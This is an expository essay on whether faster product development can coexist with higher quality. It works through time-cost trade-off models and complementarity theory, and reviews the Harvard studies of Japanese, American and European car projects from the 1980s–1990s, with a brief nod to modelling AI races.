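# Can faster product development go with higher quality? The evidence and what it implies for models of AI races

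## What does it mean to say that speed and quality are complements?

Product development is the work of turning an idea for a product into something that a factory can make and customers can buy. Firms want to do this quickly and end up with a good product. Economists who model the process usually assume that a better product takes longer to develop. Many managers would agree. Bayus reports in *Speed-to-Market and New Product Performance Trade-offs* that quite a few of them, when asked to speed up a project, reply, "Good, fast, cheap ... Pick any two."

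Some firms do not seem to have had to choose between speed and quality. In *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987) compared car projects in Japan, Europe and the United States. The best Japanese firms developed cars much faster, and their cars were at least competitive on quality.

The claim that speed and quality are complements can mean at least three things. Firms that develop products faster may also tend to make better ones. A single change of practice may make a firm's development faster and its products better. Or, in the economist's strict sense, two activities may each bring a larger benefit when the firm does more of the other. These claims need different evidence, and none of them contradicts the trade-off between speed and quality as flatly as it first seems to. Anyone who models competition between developers, whether of cars or AI, has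 to decide which one they mean.

### Lead time, engineering hours and two kinds of quality

Lead time is the calendar time from the start of work on a product concept to the product's launch. Engineering hours are the total hours of engineering work the project takes. Clark and colleagues treat a project as a network of tasks, some of which can run in parallel. The hours in all the tasks add up to the engineering hours, but lead time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. An extra week on a critical task delays the launch by a week. An extra week on any other task adds hours but delays the launch only if that task had less than a week of slack. So a firm can shorten its lead time by overlapping tasks without reducing engineering hours, and it can save many hours on tasks off the critical path without launching any earlier.

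Quality also comes in two kinds. Conformance quality is how free the delivered product is of defects, measured against its specification. Design quality is how well the product, as designed, performs and satisfies its users. A car that is a joy to drive can still arrive with a leaking door seal. The Harvard study measured mostly design quality, since its measure covered the vehicle's technical class and its ride, handling and looks as buyers saw them. Kuwashima and Fujimoto (2013), in *Performance Measurement in Product Development Research*, credit that line of work with making lead time and development productivity the field's mainstream measures. Total product quality was the third measure in the set.

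The distinction matters because the two sides of the argument often have different kinds of quality in mind. People who believe that catching faults early saves time are thinking of conformance, while those who believe that a more ambitious product takes longer are thinking of design, so both can be right.

### The case for a trade-off

There is a good case for the trade-off view, and its best-developed part concerns time and money. In the early 1960s the economists M. J. Peck and F. M. Scherer studied American weapons programmes and proposed that, over the efficient range of schedules, a project can finish sooner only by costing more. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes three ways to speed up a project, each of which raises its cost. A manager can assign more people, though each addition contributes less than the last. A manager can also start a step before the previous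 one has yielded all its information, or pay for several technical approaches at once in case some fail.

An example from Scherer (1966), *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, illustrates that last reason. A team has ten possible approaches to a problem. Each has a one-in-five chance of working, costs the same and takes one period. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the team tries all ten at once, it pays for ten approaches and has its answer after one period. If it tries them one at a time and stops at the first success, it pays for only about 4.5 on average but may need ten periods. Two batches of five cost about 6.6 approaches on average, and five batches of two cost about 5.0. So allowing a second period saves more than three approaches, while stretching the plan from five periods to ten saves about half of one. Economists call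 this time-cost curve convex because cost climbs faster and faster as the schedule shrinks. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied the same curve in company data, and later modellers cite their work as evidence for it.

Scherer himself listed some exceptions to his curve. For instance, when a team pursues several approaches at once, work on one may produce ideas for another, so a very drawn-out schedule could both take longer and cost more. But it is hard to dispute the main point that waiting lets a team learn something before it spends.

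A curve relating development time to cost bears on quality only through the budget. If a firm cannot or will not spend more to go faster, it has to sacrifice something else, most obviously the quality of the product.

Wickham Skinner, whom many consider the father of manufacturing strategy, reached a similar view about factories. *Fifty Years of the Strategic Trade-Offs Model* recounts that in a 1969 article he warned executives that every production system has built-in limits and forces its designers to compromise. He drew the practical conclusion in "The Focused Factory" in 1974. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How "Focused Factories" Deal With Disruption*, he argued that performance suffers when a business crowds too many products, markets and technologies into one plant. The consultancy Strategos likens the factory to an aircraft, which no designer can make good at every job, and quotes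 Skinner as saying that a focused factory's problems are "demanding, but limited in scope". Skinner was writing about production rather than development, and about plants that try to do too many different things, so his argument is weaker against a firm that wants to make one kind of product both quickly and well.

*New Product Development* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 1996) explicitly models the trade-off between time and performance. Two cautionary examples motivated the model. Apple's Lisa and Macintosh project of the early 1980s aimed for great leaps in performance and slipped by several quarters, and the company's earnings and share price fell steeply. General Electric made the opposite mistake when it launched a refrigerator with a new rotary compressor that failed in customers' homes, and it had to recall and fix over a million of them.

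In the model a firm sells an existing product and is developing a replacement. The market for that kind of product closes at a fixed date, as it soon does for calculators or packaged software. The team has a fixed size, on the grounds that large teams are slow to coordinate, so the firm cannot buy speed by hiring. Development has two stages. The first covers concept and design, and the second covers process design, prototypes and testing. In each stage the team improves the product at a steady rate. The firm chooses how long to spend in each stage, and this fixes both the launch date and the performance of the product:

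performance at launch = existing performance + (rate of improvement in stage one × time in stage one) + (rate of improvement in stage two × time in stage two)

The firm's share of sales is its own performance divided by the sum of its own and its rivals' performance. Each month in development is a month without sales of the new product, but it raises the firm's performance and therefore its share in all the remaining months.

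In one numerical example from Cohen and colleagues, a firm has 10 periods to develop and sell a new product in a market worth 1 per period. It has no existing product, and its rival has a performance of 1. Each period of development costs 0.01 and adds 0.2 to the new product's performance. If the firm launches after one period, it takes a sixth of the market for nine periods and makes a profit of about 1.5. If it waits until period 7, it takes 58% of the market, but for only three periods, and makes about 1.7. The best launch date is about 3.7, where the profit is about 2.6. Halving the window to 5 periods brings the best date forward only to 2.1. Cohen and colleagues also find that rushing is a mistake when the market is large and margins are high, and that a firm aiming only to break even as early as possible will launch too soon.

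This is sensible economics, but it assumes the trade-off between speed and performance. The firm can improve performance only by spending more time. Cohen and colleagues mention simultaneous engineering, in which designers and process engineers work in parallel, and say that it cuts both cost and time and makes the product easier to manufacture. But in their model the stages run one after the other.

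### Other things equal

All these arguments compare different schedules for the same firm, working in the same way. If the firm can change how it works, the trade-off may vanish, as it does in an early example by the economist Richard Nelson, which Scherer describes. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40% chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes built side by side, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. The second prototype saves both time and money because it makes the air force less likely to be stuck with a poor design.

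Scherer points out that Nelson left out a plan in which the air force builds one prototype, scraps it if it proves poor and tries another, up to three times. That costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months. Once this plan is included, going faster costs more among the plans that are not simply wasteful. Scherer gives much the same answer to General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme and insisted that the quickest way to develop a missile was also the cheapest. On Scherer's reading, Schriever was thinking of projects so slow that overheads were piling up, and those can be sped up at no extra cost.

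Scherer's 1987 comment on the Harvard car study is probably the most useful short statement of how the two views fit together. Clark and colleagues had found that projects with longer lead times also used more engineering hours, with a correlation of 0.69, which looks like the reverse of Scherer's own time-cost curve. He went back to his old records on eleven weapons programmes and found that, after allowing for technical difficulty, programmes that ran late also tended to run over budget, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.67. He still held that there is a time-cost trade-off when other things are equal, but wrote that those other things are "much more important to project outcomes than movements along the curve". He suspected that they were organisation and differences in efficiency.

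He was talking about time and cost, but the same reasoning applies to time and quality. It relies on the performance frontier, the best combinations of speed and quality that a firm can reach with its present methods. Here are four carmakers, with invented numbers.

| Firm | Best it can do on a short schedule | Best it can do on a long schedule | What it actually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 points in 48 months | 60 points in 60 months | 60 points in 60 months |
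| B | 60 points in 42 months | 70 points in 54 months | 70 points in 54 months |
| C | 70 points in 36 months | 80 points in 48 months | 80 points in 48 months |
| D | 50 points in 48 months | 60 points in 60 months | 50 points in 60 months |

Every firm faces the same trade-off along its frontier, where cutting a year of lead time lowers quality by ten points. But a survey of these firms would show only the last column, where the faster firms make the better cars. The survey would be accurate but a bad guide for the managers of C, who would lose ten points if they cut a year from the schedule.

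Firm D has the same methods as A but uses them badly, so it could save time and improve quality just by using them as well as A does. Firm A already gets all it can from those methods, so it can improve on both counts only by learning to work as B or C does, which moves its whole frontier.

The model by Cohen and colleagues behaves in the same way, although they built it to study the trade-off. Take their numerical example and double the rate at which the team improves the product, from 0.2 to 0.4. The best launch date moves from about 3.7 to about 3.1, and performance at launch rises from about 0.7 to about 1.2. Two firms that differ only in this one number would look like a refutation of the trade-off, when both are obeying it. (A more capable firm need not launch earlier, mind. In the model greater capability always leads to a better product, but over a certain range it pays the firm to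 take longer as well.)

### Three claims and the evidence each would need

The claim that faster firms tend to be better firms is the easiest to test. It takes a set of comparable firms and a measure of speed and quality for each. Mapes, New and Szwejczewski (1997), in *Performance trade‐offs in manufacturing plants*, ranked plants in this way, and found that those which ranked high on consistent quality also tended to rank high on speedy delivery and on the rate at which they introduced new products. Only product variety behaved like a conventional trade-off, which would have pleased Skinner. (Speed of delivery is how soon a plant fills an order, so it is a cousin of lead time at best.)

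The four carmakers show that a correlation like this does not establish what happens to a firm that hurries. *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs* (2011) distinguishes trade-offs that show up as negative correlations across firms from those that appear only after firms have already made their goals partly compatible. Correlation alone cannot rule out the second kind.

The claim of joint improvement is that a firm can become both faster and better by adopting some practice. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Trade-off Models* uses the image of a see-saw. Pushing one end down lifts the other, unless there is slack in the system, but raising the pivot lifts both ends. To support the claim, a study has to follow firms over time, or compare firms that adopted the practice with otherwise similar firms that did not, and it has to measure both lead time and quality. It should also count engineering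 hours, since a firm that became faster and better by doubling its staff has only paid for the improvement, as one would expect from Peck and Scherer's curve.

The strict sense of complements comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on why the practices of Japanese firms seemed to work so well together. Activities are complements, in their definition, if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the others. For two activities that a firm either adopts (1) or does not (0), with f as the payoff, the condition is

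f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0)

In words, the first activity adds at least as much to the payoff when the second is in place as when it is not. For example, the first activity could be making the factory tools before the design is final, the second could be testing prototypes early, and the payoff could be profit. The numbers are again invented.

| | Late testing | Early testing |
|---|---|---|
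| Tools cut after the design is final | f(0,0) = 10 | f(0,1) = 11 |
| Tools cut before the design is final | f(1,0) = 8 | f(1,1) = 15 |

Cutting the tools early loses 2 if the firm tests late, because the design keeps changing and the firm has to cut them again, but it gains 4 if the firm tests early. The two activities are complements because early tooling adds more value when testing is also early. A firm that tried early tooling alone would conclude that it does not work. Milgrom and Roberts use this kind of case to explain why Western firms that borrowed one Japanese practice at a time were so often disappointed.

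The two practices would not be complements if the four numbers were instead f(0,0) = 10, f(1,0) = 12, f(0,1) = 13 and f(1,1) = 14. Each practice would help with or without the other, but early tooling would add 2 without early testing and only 1 with it. If each practice also improved both speed and quality, the firm would have two joint improvements and no complementarity. With the first set of numbers, the practices were complements even though one of them did harm by itself. So neither joint improvement nor complementarity implies the other.

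The definition also concerns activities that a firm can choose to do more of, whereas speed and quality are results. If we treat speed and quality themselves as the two variables that determine the payoff, they are complements even in the model by Cohen and colleagues, where revenue is market share multiplied by time on sale. An extra month on sale is worth twice as much to a firm with 40% of the market as to a firm with 20%, so launching earlier adds more revenue when the product is better. But the firm still has to give up some quality to gain speed, and vice versa. Milgrom and Roberts address this trade-off with a separate condition on what is feasible, that raising one choice must never prevent the firm from raising another, which a firm on its performance frontier does not meet.

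Complementarity in the strict sense is the hardest of the three claims to establish. A researcher needs data on four groups of firms: those with neither practice, those with only the first, those with only the second, and those with both. *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* combines two kinds of test, one based on how productive the combinations are and the other on which practices firms adopt together. But firms choose their practices, which can bias either kind of test. If well-run firms adopt both practices and would have done well anyway, the combination will look more productive than it is. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that several common tests go wrong in this way and can all err in the same direction, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. To settle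 the matter, researchers would need something that pushes firms towards a practice for reasons unrelated to how much they stand to gain from it, such as a subsidy for testing equipment that only some regions offer.

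## Were Japanese carmakers of the 1980s both faster and better?

The Harvard study has much better data on speed than on quality. Clark and colleagues recorded the lead time and engineering hours of every project and spent most of their paper explaining why these varied. They did not measure the cars' quality in the same way, and were still collecting data on it in 1987. A reader can therefore accept the study's result about speed and still doubt its result about quality.

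### Twenty-nine projects

Twenty companies took part, eight of them Japanese, three American and nine European. According to *Project Scope and Project Performance* (Clark 1989), they built about three-quarters of the world's cars in 1987. They supplied data on 29 projects, each of which produced either an entirely new car or a major redesign with more than half its parts new. The cars went on sale between 1980 and 1987, at prices from $4,300 to over $40,000. The researchers sorted the projects by where the cars were developed, so an Opel counted as European even though General Motors owned Opel. They sent questionnaires to key members of each project, interviewed managers and engineers, and checked the figures with the companies.

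| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Average lead time (months) | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Shortest and longest lead time (months) | 35 to 51 | 50 to 77 | 46 to 97 |
| Average engineering hours (millions) | 1.16 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Fewest and most engineering hours (millions) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 | 0.7 to 6.5 |
| Average price of the car (1987 dollars) | 9,238 | 13,193 | 19,720 |

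The average Japanese project finished more than a year and a half sooner than the average American one and used about a third of the hours. Their lead times hardly overlap, since the slowest Japanese project took 51 months and the fastest American one took 50. About one in six Japanese projects launched late, compared with a third of the European projects and half of the American ones.

A footnote in the paper gives a rough estimate of what delay costs. Suppose a successful car sells 200,000 units a year for five years at a wholesale price of $7,500. That is $7.5 billion of revenue, or about $6 billion in present value at a discount rate of 10% a year. Launching four months late lowers the present value by almost $200 million. Most of the workers and machinery are already in place by then, so perhaps 60% of that reduction is lost profit, which comes to nearly $1 million a day. The estimate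 leaves out any sales lost to rivals during the delay.

The Japanese firms were faster without using extra engineering hours, contrary to what Peck and Scherer's time-cost curve might suggest. Among the Japanese projects, those that took longer also used more hours, with a correlation of 0.75 after adjusting for the type of car and the organisation of the work. Among the Western projects the correlation was only 0.10. Clark and colleagues suggest that the Japanese teams were so tightly linked, and had so little slack, that a delay in one place kept everyone else working too.

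The count of hours covers the concept, planning and engineering of the car itself, but leaves out process engineering, the design of the tools and production lines that will make it. Few of the firms kept track of those hours. A company that left its product design half-finished and let the process engineers sort it out would look more efficient than it was. Discussions with managers suggested that projects that took many hours of product engineering also tended to take many hours of process engineering, but Clark and colleagues admit that this needed testing.

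### Comparing like with like

The projects behind the raw averages were rather different. Three of the twelve Japanese projects were micro-minis, tiny cars with 0.55-litre engines that sold mostly in Japan. The average European car cost twice as much as the average Japanese one. Japanese carmakers also left much more of the engineering to their suppliers. But they designed more of each car from scratch, with 82% of the parts unique to the new model in the average Japanese project, against 62% in the average American one.

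For engineering hours, Clark and colleagues began by estimating how many hours each project would have needed if its own team had done everything. The share of the work that the team really did is

in-house share = 1 − b × [C + S × (1 − C)]

where C is the share of parts taken from other models, S is the suppliers' share of the engineering on the new parts, and b is the share of all engineering that concerns particular parts rather than the car as a whole. To find S, they counted parts that a supplier sold as its own standard product as wholly the supplier's work. They counted "black box" parts, for which the carmaker laid down the basic requirements and the supplier did the detailed engineering, as 70% the supplier's work.

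With the Japanese averages, S is 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.62, or about 0.51, and C is 0.18, so the expression in square brackets is about 0.60. The researchers put b at 0.9 for Japan, which gives an in-house share of about 46%. A Japanese team that recorded a million hours would therefore have needed about 2.2 million to do the whole job by itself. For an average American project, with b at 0.7, the in-house share is 67%, so a team that recorded a million hours would have needed 1.5 million.

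When they made this correction project by project, the averages rose to 2.7 million hours in Japan, 4.9 million in the United States and 6.4 million in Europe. American projects now used 1.8 times as many hours as Japanese ones, down from three times before the correction.

The size of the correction depends a lot on b, which the researchers estimated from interviews. Clark's 1989 paper, which covers the same projects, uses 0.7 for all three regions. That lowers the Japanese total to 2.1 million hours and makes the American total 2.4 times as large. The estimates probably don't support a more precise ratio than "about twice."

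Clark and colleagues then ran regressions, which estimate how much each feature of a project adds to its hours or lead time when the other features stay the same. They controlled for whether the car was a micro-mini, how many body types it came in (a two-door, an estate and so on) and its price. The Japanese advantage shrank from 3.2 million hours to 2.6 million, so a Western firm still needed around twice as many hours to develop a comparable car.

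Lead time could not be corrected by adding back missing hours, so they included the in-house share in the regression along with the features of the car. The Japanese advantage fell from 19.9 months to 12.5. With a standard error of 4.4 months, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 months. *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development* (Clark and Fujimoto, 1989) also estimated the real advantage at about 12 months.

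Most of that fall comes from controlling for suppliers. When Clark and colleagues controlled for price and reused parts, the gap was still 19.8 months. It was 14.5 months when they controlled for suppliers instead of reused parts.

The suppliers' contribution clearly has to be counted in engineering hours, because somebody did the work and somebody had to pay for it. It isn't obvious that lead time should be adjusted for it too. A rival with an ageing model in the showroom faces a new Japanese car a year and a half early, whoever designed the parts. Relying on capable suppliers was one of the things Japanese firms did differently, and the 12.5 months is the gap left for the other differences to explain. The larger gap is arguably the better measure of how much faster the firms were.

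Clark's 1989 paper also splits lead time into planning, which ends when top management approves the project, and the work after approval. With controls for the type of car, the Japanese firms were 7.7 months quicker in planning and 8.8 months quicker afterwards. Once Clark allowed for the in-house share, the planning advantage fell to 3.5 months, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The advantage after approval did not shrink. Clark and Fujimoto similarly found that product innovation and project scope affected planning time, while process innovation and the firm's organisational capability affected engineering time.

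### A trade-off in the same data

Clark's estimates appear to show an ordinary trade-off between speed and quality. In his regressions, raising the share of reused parts by ten percentage points cuts lead time by about three months. But reusing old parts limits how far engineers can tailor the design to the new car. Clark's preliminary analysis suggested that cars with more unique parts had higher design quality, though he had not yet studied the question properly.

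So a project manager could save time by reusing existing parts, but would probably end up with a slightly worse car. American firms reused about 38% of parts, compared with less than 20% for Japanese firms. The Japanese projects still finished much sooner, and if we take the estimate at face value, they could have saved another five or six months by reusing as many parts as the Americans did.

This is close to the invented example of the four carmakers, in which every firm faces a trade-off but some start from a better position. It is also a reason to be careful with advice, because the speed of Japanese firms is not evidence that an American firm could have stopped reusing parts without taking longer to develop its cars.

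### How good were the cars?

The 1987 paper has no systematic measure of quality, but it has some indirect evidence, including regressions that hold price constant. If buyers pay roughly what a car is worth to them, cars at the same price have roughly the same design quality. The 12.5 months would then be how much faster Japanese carmakers developed an equally good car. This method is crude, and several people who discussed the paper doubted that price was a good enough proxy for quality.

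Clark and colleagues also write that press reviews, independent tests and sales all suggested Japanese cars were, if anything, better than American ones and at least competitive with European ones. This was common knowledge in the trade at the time, and they give no scores. John Meyer, who commented on the paper when Brookings published it and was otherwise critical, thought this was one of the easier parts of their case. He thought there was plenty of direct evidence that the Japanese had not saved hours by making worse cars.

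The most interesting evidence is in a footnote about what happened at twelve of the firms when a factory started building a new model.

| Average time in months | Japan (6 firms) | United States (3 firms) | Europe (3 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start of production to start of sales | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Until productivity returned to normal | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Until quality returned to normal | 1.4 | 11 | 12 |

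Japanese plants returned to normal quality with a new model in about six weeks, while American and European plants needed most of a year. If the Japanese firms had gained their speed by skimping on design and testing, their plants should have taken the longest, because the mistakes would most likely have shown up in the factory, as doors that did not fit and workers waiting for corrected drawings. Clark and colleagues add that the Japanese designs had many fewer bugs. This evidence also partly answers the worry about process engineering, since a half-finished design would have been hard to hide once production began.

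The figures have limits. Three firms is a small sample for an average. "Normal" presumably means the plant's own usual standard, so a quick return to it does not show whose standard was higher. To compare standards, Clark and colleagues rely on defect and reliability data, in which Japanese makers led. Most importantly, start-up data measure conformance quality, so a dull car can still do well on them.

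Part of the gap in speed may come from poor conformance. Lead time includes the wait between first production and first sale, which was three months longer at American firms than at Japanese ones. The paper does not explain the wait, but if American firms spent the extra time fixing faults, those faults account for about three months of the 19-month gap in lead time.

### The total product quality index

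In their 1991 book, *Product Development Performance*, Clark and Fujimoto measured quality separately, using a total product quality index. The index scored each producer rather than each project. It combined customer satisfaction, conformance quality, expert judgements of the design, and long-run changes in the producer's market share.

Scores on the quality index did not follow the clear regional pattern seen in speed. Some Japanese producers ranked near the top and others well down the list. European makers of expensive cars scored very well, but they were slow and used a lot of engineering hours. The only producers that did well on lead time, engineering hours and quality together were a few Japanese makers of mass-market cars.

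This changes the popular story considerably. Japanese firms as a group were fast, but by this measure not all of them made better cars than their rivals, and a buyer who wanted the best car regardless of price might well have chosen one from a slow European specialist. The few all-round performers do show that a firm could achieve both speed and quality, which is inconsistent with any model in which the faster developer always has the worse product.

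The index also has weaknesses. It combines conformance quality and design quality into one number, so a producer of reliable but uninspiring cars can get the same score as a producer of exciting but fragile ones. It scores whole producers, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular fast project led to a good car. It also counts market share as quality, but a firm that releases new models sooner may gain share for that reason alone. Part of any link between speed and the index would then come from how the index is built. The customer and expert ratings have less of this problem and deserve more weight.

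### Objections to the comparison

The companies chose which projects to provide for the study, and they tended to choose ones they thought successful. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating each project as an example of its company's best practice. Comparing the companies' best projects seems fair enough, but it tells us little about their ordinary ones.

The selection could also distort the relation between speed and quality. If companies put forward projects they were proud of, either because the car was good or because it came out quickly, projects that were both slow and poor would never reach the researchers. The slow projects that did would mostly be good cars, so speed and quality would look more opposed than they really are. This would work against the finding. The bias could be different if firms in different regions had different ideas of success. A European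 maker might have put forward an excellent saloon that took eight years, and a Japanese one a modest car that took three. Nothing in the paper rules that out, although the controls for price and size should account for some of it.

The sample has only 29 projects, and they are not fully independent. All twelve Japanese projects drew on the same national labour market and much the same supplier system. The estimated "Japanese" advantage also includes the effects of anything else the Japanese firms had in common. The lead-time gap is clear even in a sample this small, since 12.5 months is nearly three times its standard error. There is much weaker evidence about which of the many differences between Japanese and Western firms produced the gap.

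Price attracted the most technical complaints. Clark and colleagues had to estimate an American price for cars that were not sold in the United States, and Meyer said that some makers, such as Mercedes, seemed to charge a higher markup there. He would have kept only cars sold in the American market. Clark and colleagues had already tried home-market prices in the regressions that predicted hours, and the results barely changed. Meyer also wanted to see the results without the micro-minis. The paper reports these only for the simple averages, where leaving those cars out adds one month and less than 200,000 hours to the Japanese figures.

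Clifford Winston raised the deeper problem that price and engineering hours depend on each other. A firm that decides to put more engineering into a car will expect to charge more for it. Clark agreed that this was a difficulty. It probably makes the Japanese advantage look smaller, because the regression attributes some hours to a car being more ambitious when they are really part of the gap. The advantage probably also looks smaller because the regression misses any quality that isn't reflected in a car's price. Clark and colleagues themselves suspected that they had understated the Japanese advantage because they lacked good data on quality.

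Meyer was also uneasy about the correction for suppliers and reused parts, which assumes that work on the car as a whole does not depend on who engineers the parts. He suggested analyzing the hours that firms had recorded, without the correction. Clark and colleagues had run a similar analysis and found the same general pattern, and Clark's 1989 paper reports one in full. With controls for the car and the in-house share, the Japanese projects used 1.5 million fewer recorded hours. They averaged 1.16 million, so the Western projects still used more than twice as many.

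The same paper suggests that the simple correction may be too small. By the formula, increasing the in-house share by ten percentage points should add about 0.4 million hours to an average team's work, but the regression estimate is almost 1 million. Clark thought the difference arose both because suppliers were more efficient than the carmakers and because projects with many new parts were harder than the number of parts would suggest.

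### Did the Americans simply have further to go?

Perhaps the most serious alternative explanation is that American engineers had to change their cars far more than Japanese engineers did, and so could have taken longer without being any worse at their jobs. Meyer observed that in the early 1970s American companies were making heavy, rear-wheel-drive cars that used a lot of fuel, while the Japanese were already making light, economical ones. By the late 1980s, family cars everywhere were becoming more like the Japanese cars of the early 1970s. Timothy Bresnahan similarly pointed out that the projects all began during or just after the second oil shock, at the end of the 1970s, when American firms were only beginning to learn how to design small cars.

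Clark replied that every project in the sample came at least one generation after the company's first major response to higher oil prices, and most came two or three generations after, so the American engineers had done this kind of work before. That is a reasonable answer to Bresnahan, but it doesn't fully answer Meyer, because a company can still be catching up in its second generation of small cars.

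The European data provide a better reply. European firms had been making small cars for decades, as Bresnahan himself noted, yet their average lead time was slightly longer than the American one and they used more hours. Their slowness was therefore not due to a lack of experience with small cars. If the Americans and Europeans were slow for different reasons, it would be a bit of a coincidence that both had average lead times of about 62 months.

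Meyer also objected that the regressions ignored launch year, because earlier cars might have been simpler. The Japanese cars came out between 1981 and 1985 and the American ones between 1984 and 1987, so this could explain a little of the difference between the two groups. It is less likely to matter for Europe, whose projects spanned the whole period.

Other explanations had less support. Engineers at all the companies used computer-aided design heavily, and the researchers saw no sign that the Japanese used it more. Larger firms were neither faster nor slower than smaller ones. Scherer wondered whether the American defence and space programmes had drawn the best engineers away from the car industry, and nobody at the discussion seems to have had an answer. If he was right, the Japanese advantage was real, but an American firm could not have matched it just by copying Japanese methods.

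Scherer was not surprised by such large differences in efficiency. He cited a study by Arnold Cooper of products that a large firm and a small firm had developed independently at almost the same time. The large firm typically spent three to eight times as much to develop essentially the same product. By comparison, a factor of two between Japanese and Western carmakers looks fairly ordinary. Scherer's explanation was that a development department can stay inefficient for years because it sells nothing on the open market, and that engineers with spare time will always find more engineering work to do.

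### What the field made of it

Michael Cusumano and Kentaro Nobeoka reviewed the research on product development in the car industry in 1992, when Clark and Fujimoto's work was central to it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the review, *Strategy, structure and performance in product development*, Cusumano and Nobeoka agreed that Japanese firms were faster and more efficient. They described the Japanese projects as moderately complex, or even rather simple after allowing for the suppliers' work. The summary mentions quality as something a researcher might measure, but the main findings it reports on performance are about speed and efficiency.

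Cusumano and Nobeoka considered the research strong but incomplete. Among other things, they wanted to know more about the mechanisms behind good performance and about how large firms run several overlapping projects at once. The second gap affects the measured hours and lead times. A carmaker might develop a suspension for one model and use it in three others. The first project then looks slow and inefficient and the rest look fast and efficient, though the firm as a whole may be doing very well. The Harvard researchers adjusted the hours for shared parts and included sharing in their lead-time regressions, but they still studied projects one at a time. A firm that is fast on each project could be slow to renew its whole range, or the other way round.

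### Which claim does the study support?

The evidence partly supports the claim that faster firms also tend to be better firms. The support is good for conformance quality, since the faster Japanese firms had fewer design bugs, smoother factory start-ups and more reliable cars. The evidence on design quality is much weaker. Japanese cars compared well with American ones, but in the 1991 index some fast producers had middling cars and some slow producers had excellent ones. The safest reading is that speed did not prevent high quality, and that a few firms managed both. Edwin Mansfield warned at the time against extending even the result on speed to other industries. *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* (Ellison, Clark and colleagues, 1995) later examined whether that result had lasted among carmakers.

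The study does not test whether speed and quality improve together, because the researchers observed each project only once. Clark and colleagues noticed that a few American and European projects used smaller teams and shared information more freely, much as the Japanese projects did, and took this as a sign that the methods could work outside Japan. This is encouraging, but they had no separate measure of those cars' quality.

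The evidence also doesn't show that speed and quality are complements in the strict sense. The researchers found that starting later stages early went with shorter lead times only in Japan, where engineers at different stages also talked to each other more. This hints that the two working practices complement each other in reducing lead time, but it is not evidence that speed and quality are complements. With so few projects, the researchers could not estimate what each practice would have done without the other.

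## Did the result last, and does it hold beyond those firms?

The last cars in the Harvard study went on sale in 1987, and by then American and European firms were starting to copy their Japanese rivals. Researchers ran the survey again in 1995 and around 2000, so there is a fairly good record of whether the Japanese firms stayed faster, but much less evidence on whether their cars were still better.

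### Carmakers in the 1990s

In the first follow-up, Ellison and colleagues found that American and European firms had moved much closer to Japanese levels of performance. They credited changes in how the firms used suppliers, overlapped the stages of development and managed projects. As individual projects were becoming more alike, they thought carmakers might next compete on how well they managed a whole range of models.

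Nobeoka and Fujimoto (2004), in *Organizational Capabilities of Product Development*, combined all three rounds of the survey. Their data covered 74 projects from nine Japanese, ten European and three American firms, with launch dates from 1980 to 1998. They excluded the development of new engines and gearboxes because these do not belong to any one model.

| Cars launched in | Lead time in months: Japan | US | Europe | Engineering hours in millions: Japan | US | Europe |
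|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | 41.0 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 1.01 | 4.14 | 4.27 |
| 1985–89 | 45.8 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 2.71 |
| 1990–94 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 1.35 | 2.26 | 3.48 |
| 1995–99 | 42.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 0.88 | 3.12 | 3.23 |

These are raw averages of small groups (the first American figure comes from just two projects), but the Japanese lead in engineering hours is large in every period. The lead in time is less steady. American firms caught up in the early 1990s, mostly by saving time at the concept stage, and were a little faster after Nobeoka and Fujimoto adjusted for the type of car and the share of the work done in-house. By the late 1990s the Americans were about 15 months behind again.

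Part of that last gap comes from differences in the cars. The American cars were larger, and American projects now designed 82% of their parts from scratch, compared with 61% for Japanese projects. In the 1980s, the Japanese share had been higher. But by the estimates in the 2004 paper, all the measured differences between the projects together explain only about four of the 15 months.

Nobeoka and Fujimoto think the Americans slipped back partly because of their success. American firms were making good money by the mid-1990s and put their effort into more valuable products instead of more efficient development. Crash-safety and environmental rules were also getting stricter everywhere. The average project used 83 prototype cars in the early 1990s and 188 in the late 1990s, with the larger increase in the West. Japanese hours still fell over the same years, which suggests that Japanese engineers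 had become much more productive.

The profits are a poor guide to which firms were better at developing cars. Fujimoto and Takeishi (2001), in *Automobiles*, point out that Chrysler, the American carmaker keenest to learn Japanese methods, earned most of its profit from light trucks. A 25% import duty protected that market, and the trucks were cheap to develop.

Nobeoka and Fujimoto prefer engineering hours to lead time as a measure of skill, because a firm may hold back a finished car when money is short or there is a labour dispute. Such delays happened in the United States but almost never in Japan. Engineering hours are a sensible measure for judging engineers, but whether a firm can be both fast and good depends on lead time, and Japan's advantage in lead time was interrupted.

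### What copying achieved

Western carmakers copied the Japanese practice of letting suppliers design parts. In the early 1980s, American carmakers designed 85% of their purchased parts themselves, measured by value, and European carmakers designed 80%. By the late 1990s, those shares had fallen to 50% and 42%. Over the same period, the share that Japanese carmakers designed themselves rose from 34% to 54%.

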